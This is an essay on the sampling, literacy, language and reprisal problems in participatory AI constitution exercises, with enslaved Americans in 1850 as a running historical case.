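That assumption looks weak. The 58% comes from Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023), a survey of 10,701 adults. The remaining 42% or so had heard nothing about it, and they are about three times the share of the 1850 population that was enslaved. By Lepkowski's formula, if the excluded 42% differed from everyone else by only ten points on some question, leaving them out would shift the result by about four points. The screening test was also stricter than Pew's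 question, because someone could easily have heard of ChatGPT without having both read about it and discussed it recently. Only 18% of Pew's respondents said they had heard a lot about it. Awareness had probably grown by the time the exercise ran, which would reduce the problem somewhat.

Awareness of ChatGPT also varied by education and race. Pew Research Center found that 41% of adults with a high school education or less had heard of it, compared with about eight in ten with a postgraduate degree. About half of Black and Hispanic adults had heard of it, compared with about six in ten white adults and 78% of Asian adults. Huang and colleagues could balance income among the people who passed the test, but they did not balance education and could not balance race.

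Some sort of filter is reasonable when the question is how a chatbot should talk to its users, because people who do not know what a chatbot is will struggle to suggest rules for one. But a person can be badly affected by a model without having read about it, and the woman in Virginia would not have needed to follow the news to have a view on whether it should help a slave catcher. An interviewer could have explained the relevant facts in a few minutes. Huang and colleagues themselves recommend more education for communities with little experience of generative AI, which seems a much better remedy than a test that keeps them out.

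The team considered other ways of recruiting, including social media advertisements, newspaper opinion pieces and their own contacts. They also considered snowball sampling, in which each participant leads the researchers to others, starting from professional groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. They chose the representative sample as a manageable first step. CIP then described the participants as "a representative group of 1,000 Americans". Lepkowski warns against this kind of unqualified statement when a sampling frame has left people out. In the paper, however, the team says it avoids strong claims that the participants represent the will of the US public as a whole.

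OpenAI's grant teams had the same kind of problem when recruiting across the digital divide. OpenAI attributes it to the limited reach or availability of most of the recruitment platforms it consulted. Some teams also noticed that their online recruits were optimistic about AI, and this optimism was associated with more enthusiasm for how AI models behave. So the teams had both conditions for coverage error, because a group was missing and its members probably held different opinions about AI, the subject of the exercise.

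Organisers can do without a sampling frame by inviting comments from anyone. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied three such government consultations on AI. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. More than half of the Colombian responses came from academics. None of the governments publicised its call widely, and the few people who answer such calls tend to follow policy closely. In 1850 an open call would probably have been a newspaper notice, and enslaved people would have heard about it only if their owners happened to discuss it in front of them.

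### People outside the frame today

An online panel today would miss several large groups for reasons related to those that would have excluded enslaved people in 1850, although nobody now is in quite the position enslaved people were in.

People in forced labour are the closest present-day case. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, estimated in 2022 that 27.6 million people were in forced labour at any one time in 2021. A perfect random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would include three or four of them on average. As in 1850, the person who profits from the work often controls whom the worker can talk to. Internet access does not solve this. In 2025 Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who had been held in a compound on the Myanmar border and forced to run online scams, told Reuters that workers there used ChatGPT. He might well have passed a test of familiarity with AI,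 but he was not free to join a survey panel.

Prisoners come closest in law to enslaved people, because the amendment that abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 made an exception for the punishment of crime. The Prison Policy Initiative, a research group, counted nearly two million people in American prisons, jails and other detention in 2025. All but a small number of minors fit the phrase "US adults". But Lepkowski notes that surveys often leave out prisons because they do not count as housing, and most prisoners cannot use the open internet.

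Undocumented migrants are a larger group. In 2025 Pew researchers estimated that 14 million people were living in the United States without full legal permission in 2023, including some with temporary protection from deportation. That is about 4% of the population, or roughly 40 people in a sample of 1,000. Some probably belong to online panels, but panel companies can't reliably tell how many. Door-to-door surveys can miss them too, because a householder may deliberately leave out a resident who wants to avoid the authorities.

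People without internet access are by far the largest group. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, estimated that 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of the world's population, were offline in 2025.

By the same formula, leaving out a small group barely changes the national figure. Prisoners are about 0.6% of the US population. If they differed from everyone else by 68 points on some question, as enslaved and free people did in the example above, leaving out every one of them would shift the national figure by about 0.4 points, much less than random chance would in a sample of 1,000. A survey statistician could reasonably leave prisons out. That would be a serious mistake in an exercise meant to find out what a model's rules might do to people, because it would exclude the only people who could describe life in prison from the inside. Enslaved people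 in 1850 were numerous enough that leaving them out would have moved the national average. If they had been 0.6% of the population, slavery would have been just as bad, but the error from leaving them out would have been negligible by the standard check for coverage error.

### Methods for reaching hidden populations

Researchers who study drug use, sex work or trafficking cannot get a list of the people they want to interview, so they have developed several ways to sample without one. Organisers with today's norms could have tried these methods in 1850.

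Network scale-up is the easiest method to carry out, because interviewers don't have to meet anyone in the hidden group. They ask ordinary people how many people they know, and how many of those belong to the group. Suppose 1,000 free Americans knew 300 people each and together reported 390 fugitives from slavery. Fugitives would then make up 390 of 300,000 acquaintances, or 0.13%, which is about 30,000 people in a population of 23.2 million. The estimate is reliable only if people know which of their acquaintances belong to the group, and if members of the group have about as many acquaintances as anyone else. A fugitive living in Philadelphia had good reason to hide his past, so the method would probably have given too low a figure. On a plantation it would have been close to useless, because it only estimates the size of a group, and the census already supplied the number of enslaved people.

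Asking relatives gets closer to testimony. For the ILO's 2017 global estimates, interviewers in 48 countries asked people about forced labour in their own lives and among their immediate family. This can reach someone whom an employer keeps out of sight, if that person has free relatives who know what has happened. In 1850, whether an enslaved person had such relatives depended heavily on the state. Maryland had about 75,000 free Black people and 90,000 enslaved people, and many families included both. Mississippi had about 930 free Black people and nearly 310,000 enslaved people. Sale also separated families, so the relatives of someone sold south from Maryland might not have known whether she was alive. A free husband could have reported that an owner had sold his wife's children, but he would have been guessing at much of what she thought.

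Respondent-driven sampling is the only one of these methods in which researchers hear from the hidden group directly. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced it in 1997 in a study of people who injected drugs. Researchers first interview a few members of the group and give each some coupons, often three, to pass on to other members they know. Anyone who brings a coupon to the interview site gets an interview, a payment and more coupons. People with many contacts are more likely to receive a coupon, so analysts give their answers less weight. After enough rounds, the make-up of the sample should depend very little on who was interviewed first.

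The method has reached people in some of the situations described above. In a study published in 2012, the criminologist Sheldon Zhang used it to interview 826 undocumented Spanish-speaking workers in San Diego County, and estimated that about 31% had experienced treatment that met the legal definition of trafficking. But when Sharad Goel and Matthew Salganik simulated the method on real social networks in 2010, they found its estimates much less precise than researchers had assumed.

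This kind of sampling would have worked on plantations only if chains of acquaintance linked one plantation to the next, and they did. Many enslaved people had husbands or wives on other farms. Paterson suggests that perhaps 15% of enslaved people were hired out to someone other than their owner, which gave them contacts elsewhere. In 1775 two men from Georgia told John Adams that news could travel several hundred miles among enslaved people in a week or two.

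The interviews would have been harder to arrange, because an enslaved person usually needed a written pass to leave the farm and patrols stopped people without one. The organisers would have needed interviewers who could meet people where they already went, perhaps at a Sunday market or a religious meeting, and recruitment coupons whose purpose a patroller would not recognise. The sample would still have leaned towards towns, the border states and people whose work took them onto the roads. Weighting could have corrected some of this bias, but a field hand with no contacts beyond one isolated plantation would have had no chance of receiving a coupon.

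Those gaps would matter a great deal for estimating a percentage, but less for testimony, since a few dozen first-hand accounts are enough to establish that owners sold children away from their mothers. Accounts were easiest to collect across the border in Canada. In 1855 Benjamin Drew, a Boston journalist, travelled through Canadian towns and recorded the stories of more than a hundred people who had escaped, including a short statement from Harriet Tubman. He needed only the names of the towns where refugees had settled, not a sampling frame.

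## Literacy and language barriers

Benjamin Drew could collect more than a hundred accounts in Canada partly because he did the writing and the refugees only had to talk. Participants in AI participatory processes usually have to read statements or model responses on a screen and type any point they want to add. In 1850 these requirements would have shut out most enslaved people, including many whom the organisers had worked hard to find.

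### The laws against teaching

Colonial Americans treated reading and writing as separate skills. Children first learned to read print, usually from a woman, and some later learned to write from a trained man. *Reading for the Enslaved, Writing for the Free* (Monaghan, 2000) shows that early laws on slavery followed the same division. In 1740, after a major slave revolt, South Carolina set a £100 fine for teaching an enslaved person to write or employing one as a scribe, but it did not ban teaching them to read. Slaveholders feared that enslaved people who could write would forge travel passes, while many Christians wanted enslaved people to read the Bible.

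From about 1820, slaveholders increasingly feared reading too. In 1829 David Walker, a free Black clothes dealer in Boston, published a pamphlet calling for the emancipation of enslaved people everywhere, and copies soon reached Savannah, Richmond and New Orleans. Georgia banned all teaching of Black people that December, and other states followed. Nat Turner, who led a revolt in Virginia in 1831, was literate and deeply religious, which convinced many white southerners that even Bible reading was dangerous.

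| State | Year | What the law banned |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 1829 | Teaching any Black person, enslaved or free, to read or write |
| Louisiana | 1830 | Teaching enslaved people |
| North Carolina | 1830 | Teaching enslaved people, except arithmetic |
| Alabama | 1831 | Teaching any Black person |
| South Carolina | 1834 | Teaching any Black person |
| Virginia | 1819 and 1830–31 | Schools for Black people, and paid teaching of enslaved people by whites |
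| Missouri | 1847 | Schools teaching Black people to read or write |

Monaghan lists Missouri among the states that never passed such a law, along with Florida, Kentucky, Maryland and Mississippi. She seems to have missed the Missouri General Assembly's *An Act respecting slaves, free negroes and mulattoes*, which forbade anyone to "keep or teach any school" for that purpose. With Missouri included, seven of the fifteen slave states restricted teaching by 1850, though some accounts add Mississippi.

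North Carolina's legislators banned teaching enslaved people to read and write because, they declared in the law, it "has a tendency to excite dissatisfaction in their minds" and leads to rebellion. The penalty depended on the teacher, according to NC Anchor, a state history site that reprints the law. A white teacher faced a fine of $100 to $200 or prison, a free Black teacher 20 to 39 lashes, and an enslaved teacher 39 lashes. Organisers of a participatory constitution process would have broken this law if they had given enslaved participants reading lessons to prepare them.

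The courts rarely enforced these laws against white people. In the best-known case, a Virginia jury fined Margaret Douglass one dollar for having her daughter teach free Black people, although the judge then sent her to jail for a month. Slaveholders did most of the enforcing themselves, whether or not their state had a law. Arkansas never specifically prohibited enslaved people from learning, but slaveholders there generally prevented it, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *Slave Literacy*. Cornelius (1992) likewise found in *When I Can Read My Title Clear* that the legal restrictions were less extensive than people commonly think and that the punishments were brutal and widespread.

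Many people also believed that teaching enslaved people to read was illegal in states that had no such law. When Hugh Auld of Baltimore discovered that his wife was teaching the young Frederick Douglass to read, he told her it was unlawful, though Maryland did not ban it. Monaghan writes that enslaved people everywhere believed it was illegal for them to learn, and that others encouraged this belief. Running a constitution process only in states without a ban would therefore have helped much less than one would expect from the laws alone.

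### How many enslaved people could read

Historians usually estimate that 5% to 10% of enslaved people could read. Monaghan calls this "a guess at best", and a much better estimate seems unlikely because the census did not record literacy on the slave schedules.

Other evidence suggests that the figure was low. North Carolina slaveholders advertised for 2,661 runaways between 1775 and 1840 and identified only 99 of them, or 3.7%, as able to write their own passes. Some slaveholders probably did not know whether the people they held could read or write, and more of the runaways may have been able to read than to write.

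Free Black people were far more literate than enslaved people. Du Bois reports in *Black Reconstruction in America* that 91,736 of the 488,070 free Black people in the 1860 census could not read and write. The census recorded literacy only for people over twenty. If about half the free Black population was over twenty, nearly two in five of those adults could not read and write, compared with nine in ten or more among enslaved people.

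Some enslaved people decided not to pursue literacy. Ortiz (2022), in *To Read or Not to Read*, examined a sample of the interviews that the WPA, a federal programme, conducted with formerly enslaved people in the 1930s. Of 132 testimonies, 35 described someone pursuing literacy, 82 described not pursuing it and 15 were unclear. In 89 of the 94 cases where Ortiz found a reason for not trying, the reason stemmed from white hostility. George Thompson bought a spelling book with money he earned gathering ginseng on Sundays, but gave up after three severe whippings.

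Ortiz thinks the true share who never tried was higher, since many interviewees spoke for everyone on a plantation and he counted each interviewee as one person. But most people interviewed in the 1930s had been children or teenagers under slavery. Some might have learned to read later if slavery had continued, so the sample is weak evidence about adults in 1850.

A random sample of 1,002 Americans would have included about 138 enslaved people. If 5% to 10% of enslaved people could read, 7 to 14 of the 138 would have passed a reading test. If nine in ten free people passed the same test, enslaved people's share of the sample would have fallen from 13.8% to between 1% and 2%. At the rate in the runaway advertisements, only about five of the 138 could have written their own statement.

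The few enslaved people who could read would not have been typical. Charlie Davenport told a WPA interviewer in Mississippi that house servants had learned to read while field hands like him had not. Organisers who heard only from those who could read would have learned much more about life in the owner's house than about picking cotton.

### The Amistad captives and Omar ibn Said

In 1850, most enslaved people in the United States had been born there and spoke English. But many in Louisiana spoke French or a French-based creole, and people on the coast of South Carolina and Georgia spoke Gullah, a creole with English vocabulary and strong African influences. Two cases from the 1830s show what could happen when the authorities did not know a person's language.

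In August 1839 the US Navy seized a Spanish schooner, the Amistad, off Long Island. Its African captives had revolted on the way from Havana and killed the captain. José Ruiz, a planter who claimed most of them as his property, spoke English and gave a judge his account within days. The captives, most of whom spoke Mende, a language from what is now Sierra Leone, could not answer him.

Josiah Gibbs, a language scholar at Yale, visited the Amistad captives in jail and learned to count to ten in Mende. He then walked around the New York docks counting aloud until a sailor named James Covey recognised the numbers. The British navy had rescued Covey from a slave ship. With Covey interpreting, the captives described how slave traders had seized them in Africa and shipped them to Cuba, where Spanish law had banned the import of slaves since 1820. The case depended so heavily on Covey that when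 he fell ill in November, the court put off the trial until January.

Three of the captives, including their leader Cinqué, then testified through him. The judge ruled that they had been born free. In 1841 John Quincy Adams, who had brought the slaves' petition to the House four years earlier, helped argue the captives' case before the Supreme Court, which freed them.

The captives' language also helped to expose a lie in Ruiz's papers, which gave them Spanish names and described them as long-standing residents of Cuba. They knew almost no Spanish. Organisers who had excluded them for failing a language test would have lost some of the best evidence in the case. But finding Covey took weeks, and it depended on a professor who had time to search and abolitionists who paid for the defence. A survey organiser with a thousand interviews to finish might have recorded "no common language" and gone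 on to the next person.

Omar ibn Said could read and write Arabic, but very few of the people around him could read it. He was born around 1770 in what is now Senegal and studied Islam for about 25 years before slave traders took him to Charleston in 1807. He ran away from a harsh owner and was jailed in North Carolina, where he wrote in Arabic on the walls of the jail. In 1831, the year after North Carolina banned teaching enslaved people to read or write, he wrote a short account of his life in Arabic. It is the only Arabic autobiography by an enslaved person in the United States known to survive.

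The account begins with a chapter of the Qur'an about God's dominion over all things. Several scholars interpret this as a quiet denial that one person can own another. A full English translation did not appear in print until 1925. Before then, white admirers of Omar could give his writing whatever meaning they imagined. Someone labelled a page he wrote in 1857 as the Lord's Prayer, but it is a chapter of the Qur'an about people entering God's religion in crowds.

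Omar was literate, but a process run in English would still suit him poorly. Even if the organisers let him take part, they would need someone other than his owner's friends to translate his writing.

### How much reading the AI processes require

OpenAI's 2025 survey required participants to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and read 20 to 80 model responses. For each prompt, they also rated six criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, and could add their own (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, *CoVal*, 2026). North Carolina's law against teaching enslaved people to read made an exception for arithmetic, so an enslaved man there could legally have been taught the scale, but not how to read the criteria he was scoring.

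Participants could write their justifications in their native language. This helps people who read English comfortably but express themselves better in another language, and there must have been many, since the participants came originally from more than 50 countries. It does not help people who cannot read the prompts. Omar could have written his justifications in Arabic, but he could not have read the English responses he was supposed to rank.

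OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and its other criteria introduced selection bias. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Chile, Mexico and Japan, where most people do not read English well. Those who do tend to have more education and more contact with foreigners. The Japanese participants may therefore have had more in common with the Americans than Japanese adults in general do. If so, the survey understated disagreement between countries.

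I think using one language was defensible for a first experiment. Participants were ranking responses partly on tone, and a translation can turn a gentle refusal into a curt one, so people reading different versions would not quite be judging the same thing.

It looks less necessary now that AI models translate so much better and Anthropic has studied its own users in 70 languages.

For Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues changed Polis so that participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsense because people saw what others had already proposed. But it also meant that slow readers had to get through up to 30 statements before they could contribute one. The people most likely to give up at that point are those whose views the organisers would find hardest to guess.

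### Removing unclear statements

A participant must write a statement clearly enough for the organisers to keep it. Huang and colleagues removed statements that were offensive, irrelevant, duplicated, nonsensical or "too badly phrased to be understood", though they rewrote statements instead of deleting them where they could. This reduced the 1,127 submissions to 275.

Hitzig and colleagues used language models to clean the criteria that participants wrote for CoVal, the dataset from OpenAI's survey. The models removed entries that ignored the instructions, such as "+1", and entries that contradicted themselves, had little to do with the prompt or were unclear. About 15,000 criteria remained, including those the researchers supplied.

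The case for cleaning the list of statements is strong. Gibberish takes votes away from real proposals, and a person who has struggled to write one good sentence has as much to lose from that as anyone. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast 38,252 votes, or about 139 for each of the 275 remaining statements. Spread over all 1,127 statements, that would be about 34 votes each, and the margin of error on a statement's support would roughly double, from 8 percentage points to 17.

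Neither team insisted on polished English. Huang and colleagues kept a statement that AI "should be humanity's helpers", and Hitzig and colleagues deliberately kept criteria with spelling and grammar mistakes when the meaning was usable. In 1723 an enslaved man in Virginia spent five weeks of stolen time writing to the Bishop of London, asking him to "Reléese us out of this Cruell Bondegg". He apologized for his bad writing (quoted in Monaghan), but a careful moderator or a current language model would understand him.

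The harder cases are sentences that a moderator misunderstands without realizing it, or wrongly dismisses as unintelligible. Many white Americans dismissed Gullah as broken English until the linguist Lorenzo Dow Turner published a study of its African sources in 1949. In present-day African American English, "the AI be guessing" means that it guesses habitually. A moderator who changed this to "the AI is guessing" would turn a complaint about a pattern into a remark about one occasion.

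Even rewriting a proposal in standard English can change its meaning. Huang and colleagues, for example, changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users". The original has no object, so it could also protect someone whom a user wants help harassing, while the new version protects only users. The participant may well have meant only users, but the woman in Virginia would not have been a user, and the same small edit to her proposal about slave catchers would have defeated its purpose.

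Hitzig and colleagues quote "No resignation form updated," as an example of an unclear entry. If the prompt was about leaving a job, the writer may have been complaining that the response didn't supply a revised letter. The entry may also mean nothing. The only reliable way to find out is to ask the writer, which a chatbot could do before the participant leaves.

Automatic filters have a poor record with dialect. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web text for training language models, whose makers had discarded any page containing a word from a list of bad words. The filter had removed about 42% of documents in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in white-aligned English. These figures do not apply to CoVal, because the models that cleaned it are far less crude than a word list, but they show that a large gap can go unnoticed until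 someone measures it. OpenAI could check for a similar gap in CoVal by comparing removal rates across participants' education and native language.

Clear writing is also becoming less reliable evidence that a participant is a real person. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered online surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. A filter that rewards fluency will accept an agent like that, because it writes good English, and reject a tired person typing in a second language.

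### Whether speech solves the problem

Letting people talk is the obvious way to include those who can't read or write, and OpenAI's grant programme tested it. Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, held focus groups online and in person. OpenAI reports that the team had difficulty transcribing Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon, all major Philippine languages, because readily available tools such as OpenAI's Whisper worked less well in those languages. People who could speak freely in the sessions were still at a disadvantage once the organisers turned the recordings into text.

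Speech recognition has improved a great deal since that work in 2023. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which covers more than 1,600 languages, including about 500 that no earlier system had covered. It got fewer than one character in ten wrong in 78% of its languages. Most of the rest had under ten hours of training recordings. The Rappler team would very probably have an easier time today, but speakers of languages with so few recordings might not.

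An average for a whole language can also hide poor results for some of its speakers. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' speech recognition systems on interviews with Americans. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now obsolete, but in 2024 Kalvin Chang and colleagues still found higher error rates on African American English in several newer speech models trained mainly on unlabelled audio.

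Transcription software can also invent text, which is worse than missing a word. Koenecke and another group of colleagues reported in 2024 that Whisper had invented whole phrases in about 1% of the recordings they tested, and that 38% of the inventions were harmful, for instance because they added violence. Whisper invented text more often when speakers paused for longer. Someone describing the sale of her children might pause often, and a reader could not tell from the transcript which sentences were hers.

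Small exercises can avoid most of this by paying people to transcribe. If each of the 138 enslaved people in the imagined sample spoke for an hour, and each hour took five hours to transcribe, one person could finish in about 690 hours, or roughly four months. One of OpenAI's grants would easily cover the cost. Automatic transcription is hard to avoid with 80,000 participants but isn't necessary with 1,000.

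The participants would also need to hear the results. An organiser can read a summary aloud and ask whether it is right. Otherwise, participants who cannot read have to trust that the organisers reported their requests accurately.

### Deliberation among people who cannot read

Some organisers have gone further and run whole deliberations by speech. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised the Deliberative Poll, the method behind Meta's Community Forums. In 2014 he and researchers at Makerere University ran two of them in Bududa and Butaleja, rural districts of eastern Uganda that suffer from landslides and floods. They recruited a random sample of roughly 200 people in each district. Because many participants could not read, they presented the background information on film and interviewers asked the survey questions aloud. Participants discussed subjects such as resettlement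 and population growth, then answered the survey again.

A Deliberative Poll followed in 2015 in Tamale, a city in northern Ghana, where about 200 residents discussed water, sanitation and food supply. In both countries, participants changed their minds on a number of proposals after the discussions, so they evidently did more than repeat the views they arrived with.

In mixed groups, the educated may lead everyone else. Fishkin and his colleagues check for this by testing whether groups move towards the views that their more advantaged members held at the start, and in Uganda they found no consistent movement. That is encouraging, but the test measures whose opinions prevailed, not who spoke, so a woman could sit silently through two days of discussion without affecting the result.

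Evidence on a much larger scale comes from India, whose constitution provides for village assemblies called gram sabhas, where residents can question officials about public works and welfare. In a 2005 paper, Timothy Besley, Rohini Pande and Vijayendra Rao found that disadvantaged groups in southern India were more likely to attend, and that villages that held meetings directed more of their welfare benefits to the neediest people. Paromita Sanyal and Rao later analysed nearly 300 assembly transcripts in *Oral Democracy* and concluded that the assemblies could give people a real voice even where inequality and illiteracy were high.

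In a 2019 analysis of village assembly transcripts from Tamil Nadu, Ramya Parthasarathy, Rao and Nethra Palaniswamy found that women were less likely than men to speak or set the agenda, and less likely to get a relevant answer from officials when they did speak. In villages where a quota required a woman president, women were not much more likely to speak, but those who did were more likely to get a proper response.

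Illiteracy by itself would therefore not have prevented a useful exercise in 1850. An organiser could have read the questions aloud and hired people to write down the answers. The Tamil Nadu results suggest taking as much care over who chaired the discussion. Frederick Douglass, who was running a newspaper in Rochester, New York, that year, would have been an excellent chair.

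## Fear of reprisal and candid testimony

Reading the questions aloud would have let most enslaved people answer them, but an honest answer could be dangerous. In his 1845 autobiography, Douglass wrote that the planter Edward Lloyd held so many people in slavery that he did not know them all by sight. Lloyd met one of them on a Maryland road and asked the man whether his owner treated him well. The man did not recognise Lloyd and said no. Two or three weeks later, the man was in chains and on his way south with a slave trader from Georgia.

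Douglass added that slaveholders sometimes sent spies to find out what enslaved people thought of their treatment, and that most of them almost always told strangers they were contented and their masters were kind. Interviewers for a constitution process in 1850 would also have been strangers, so they would probably have heard the same answers.

### Concealed views and sincere ones

The political scientist James C. Scott gave the best-known account of this caution in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He distinguished the public transcript, which is what subordinates say and do in front of those who dominate them, from the hidden transcript, which is what they say where the powerful cannot observe them. On a plantation, the public transcript might be praise for the owner in his yard, and the hidden transcript a conversation about him in the cabins that night.

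In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran examines preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In his model, a person weighs the satisfaction of speaking honestly against the rewards and punishments that other people attach to the answer. When many people misrepresent what they want, each may wrongly think that the rest support the existing order. That order can then collapse surprisingly fast once a few of them speak up.

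People share what Scott calls a hidden transcript, whereas someone who falsifies a preference, in Kuran's sense, may never have told anybody the truth. Scott's description probably fits enslaved people better, since they would have had little doubt about what the others in the cabins thought of slavery. Kuran's may fit white southerners who disliked slavery and kept quiet about it.

A person can also sincerely accept being enslaved. She might think slavery is just, which Scott believed was rare among people in such positions, or she might think only that it will never end. In that case she could truthfully tell an interviewer that she wants Sundays off, and not mention freedom.

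An organiser who hears "I am content" cannot tell from the words alone whether the speaker means them. Having a different listener ask again helps. If the answer changes, the speaker is hiding something from at least one listener. If it stays the same, she may be sincere or equally afraid of both.

### The WPA interviews

The WPA interviews of the 1930s come close to this test. Interviewers in 17 states spoke to more than 2,300 people who had been enslaved. More than two-thirds of them were over 80, according to the sociologist Norman Yetman. He thinks they were a good cross-section of the enslaved population, except that they had been young during slavery. White people conducted roughly 1,900 of the interviews. Some of these interviewers came from families that had enslaved the people they interviewed, according to Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?*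 (2016).

Several of the people interviewed described how they or others held back what they knew. Israel Massie, a minister in Virginia, said, "I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin' 'cause I'm skeer'd to make enemies." Martin Jackson of Texas said that many old people shut the door before telling the truth about slavery, and that when the door was open, they talked about how kind their masters had been.

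The historian Paul Escott read the whole collection for *Slavery Remembered* (1979) and coded each interview by hand. He found that 26% of people with a white interviewer expressed an unfavourable view of their former master, compared with 39% of those with a Black interviewer. When asked about food, 72% of people with a white interviewer said it had been good, compared with 46% of those with a Black interviewer. If people answered Black interviewers honestly, white interviewers missed a third of the unfavourable views.

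*I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin* (Kambhampati, 2018), a Yale undergraduate thesis, counted words in the 1,463 interviews for which the interviewer's race is known. White people conducted 1,177 of these interviews and Black people conducted 286. Words for whipping came up 0.41 times per interview with a white interviewer and 1.15 times with a Black one.

Black interviewers also handed in longer texts, averaging about 1,020 words compared with 740 for white interviewers, so almost any word should appear more often in them. Kambhampati describes the averages as already adjusted for length, but they look like averages of raw counts, because multiplying each by the number of interviews gives a whole number (480 mentions of whipping to white interviewers and 330 to Black ones). The last column of the table adjusts for length by dividing each ratio by 1.38.

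| Words | Per interview, white interviewer | Per interview, Black interviewer | Ratio | Ratio adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whip, whipped, whipping | 0.41 | 1.15 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Breed, bred, breeding | 0.04 | 0.12 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Ku Klux Klan | 0.37 | 0.72 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Slave patrollers | 0.19 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Beat, hurt | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Happy | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

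The difference in length is therefore too small to explain the gap on whipping, but it accounts for most of the gap on beating. Adjusting for length may also overcorrect, because people who feel safe talk for longer. A separate measure of how warmly people spoke of their masters showed no significant difference, though Kambhampati attributes this to the software, which counted "free" as a negative word.

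Differences between states might also explain part of the gap, since white interviewers conducted all 177 of the North Carolina interviews in the thesis and Black interviewers conducted 46 of the 50 from Florida. Arkansas allows a comparison within one state, with 574 interviews by white people and 161 by Black people. The gap on whipping looks very large there, at 0.29 mentions with white interviewers and 2.46 with Black interviewers.

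The Arkansas and national figures for whipping cannot both be right. An average of 2.46 over 161 interviews comes to 396 mentions, but the full set of 286 interviews, which includes those 161, has only 330. The Arkansas counts for "beat" and "hurt" don't have this problem, and they show 0.28 mentions against 0.94, a wider gap than in the country as a whole, so geography is unlikely to be the main explanation. But interviewers were not assigned at random, and a handful of people conducted most of the Arkansas interviews, so one interviewer who always asked about punishment could have raised the average considerably.

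People may have said much the same things to everyone, with white interviewers writing less of it down, and this is harder to rule out. The interviewers worked from notes and memory, and state and national editors then revised the texts. Tilton (2019), in *Race and Place*, found that white interviewers used dialect spellings such as "wuz" and "dere" more than twice as often as Black interviewers did, so the same speech could look very different on paper. These spellings may even have distorted the word counts, because Kambhampati corrected only misspellings that appeared more than 25 times. A rarer spelling of "whipping" would have gone uncounted, mostly in white interviewers' texts.

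Whitwell (2020), in *No'm, I aint tellin' no lies. It de gospel truf*, compares two interviews that were almost certainly with the same formerly enslaved woman. Jessie Butler, who was white, interviewed Susan Hamlin at 17 Henrietta Street in Charleston, and Augustus Ladson, who was Black, interviewed Susan Hamilton at the same address. Both texts describe a nurse whom a Mr Fuller had enslaved and hired out for seven dollars a month.

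Hamlin told Butler that it was fair for Fuller to take her wages, and that he got his slaves "so he could be good to dem". She told Ladson about women slaveholders hung from ceilings and whipped to death, and about people who screamed night and day because their relatives had just been sold. Hamlin believed Butler came from the welfare office, and Butler did not correct her. At her age Hamlin depended on charity, so she had good reason to sound grateful.

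Differences between states or between interviewees cannot explain this contrast. Selective note-taking might explain some of it, but Butler would have had to invent the praise as well as leave out the violence. Fear and dependence are the most likely explanation for much of the gap in the statistics, given the Hamlin interviews and what Massie and Jackson said about their own caution.

Some formerly enslaved people did speak plainly, or partly so, to white interviewers. James Bolton of Georgia told one that his master never drew blood, "but he sho' could burn 'em up with that lash". Wilson (2022), in *I ain’ mad now and I know taint no use to lie*, describes Henrietta Butler of Louisiana, who in 1940 told a white woman with open anger about her owner's physical and sexual violence. Wilson argues that showing anger was risky because white southerners punished Black people for it. Margrett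 Nickerson told a Black interviewer in Florida that she could talk about her owner because she had prayed the malice out of her heart. An interviewer who asks only for calm, constructive suggestions may therefore lose testimony from people who cannot give it calmly.

### Seventy years after slavery

These people had all been legally free for about seventy years. No one could sell them or their children, and most of the slaveholders they described were dead. They still feared white neighbours, the Klan and losing a pension or relief payment, and these fears were enough to change what they told interviewers.

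People still enslaved in 1850 had far more to lose than those interviewed during the Depression, so the gap between what they told a white stranger and what they told one another was probably much wider. The interviews cannot show how much wider, partly because the speakers had been so young under slavery, and partly because people who were hungry during the Depression may have remembered plantation food fondly regardless of who interviewed them.

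Even moderate concealment would have distorted a survey. In the earlier example, 39% of the whole population favoured abolition, but a survey that left out enslaved people reported 30%. Suppose the organisers reached every enslaved person in the sample, but half of those who favoured abolition were afraid to say so. The survey would report 33%. If all of them were afraid, it would report 26%, which is further from the truth than the 30% reported when enslaved people were left out.

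The break-even point is 30%. If a smaller share of the enslaved participants admitted to wanting abolition, including them would make the estimate worse. The estimate would also look much more authoritative, because the organisers could truthfully say that they had asked enslaved people.

### A complaints office during slavery

Enslaved people in Berbice, a British colony in South America that is now part of Guyana, could complain to an official about the people who held them. Britain took the colony from the Dutch and kept the Dutch office of Fiscal, the chief legal officer, who heard such complaints. From 1826 there was also a Protector of Slaves. The law that set up the post, reproduced by UNB Libraries, required the Protector to swear to act "without fear, favour, or partiality" and barred him from owning slaves.

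Clerks wrote down what the complainants said. The historian Randy Browne, in The Junto's *Q&A with Randy M. Browne* (2018), calls the Fiscal's record nearly verbatim. Burnard agrees in *Hearing Slaves Speak*, although the clerks tidied up the dialect. Unlike the WPA interviews, these records contain statements people made while still enslaved, to an official who could fine their owners.

In 1824/25, a little under 4% of the colony's enslaved population, 768 people, brought complaints. They complained about floggings, overwork, short rations, the sale of relatives, and managers who forced sick people to work. More than half of all the complaints in the records concern ten managers. Nearly three-quarters of the plantations, which held two-thirds of the enslaved people, produced no complaints that year.

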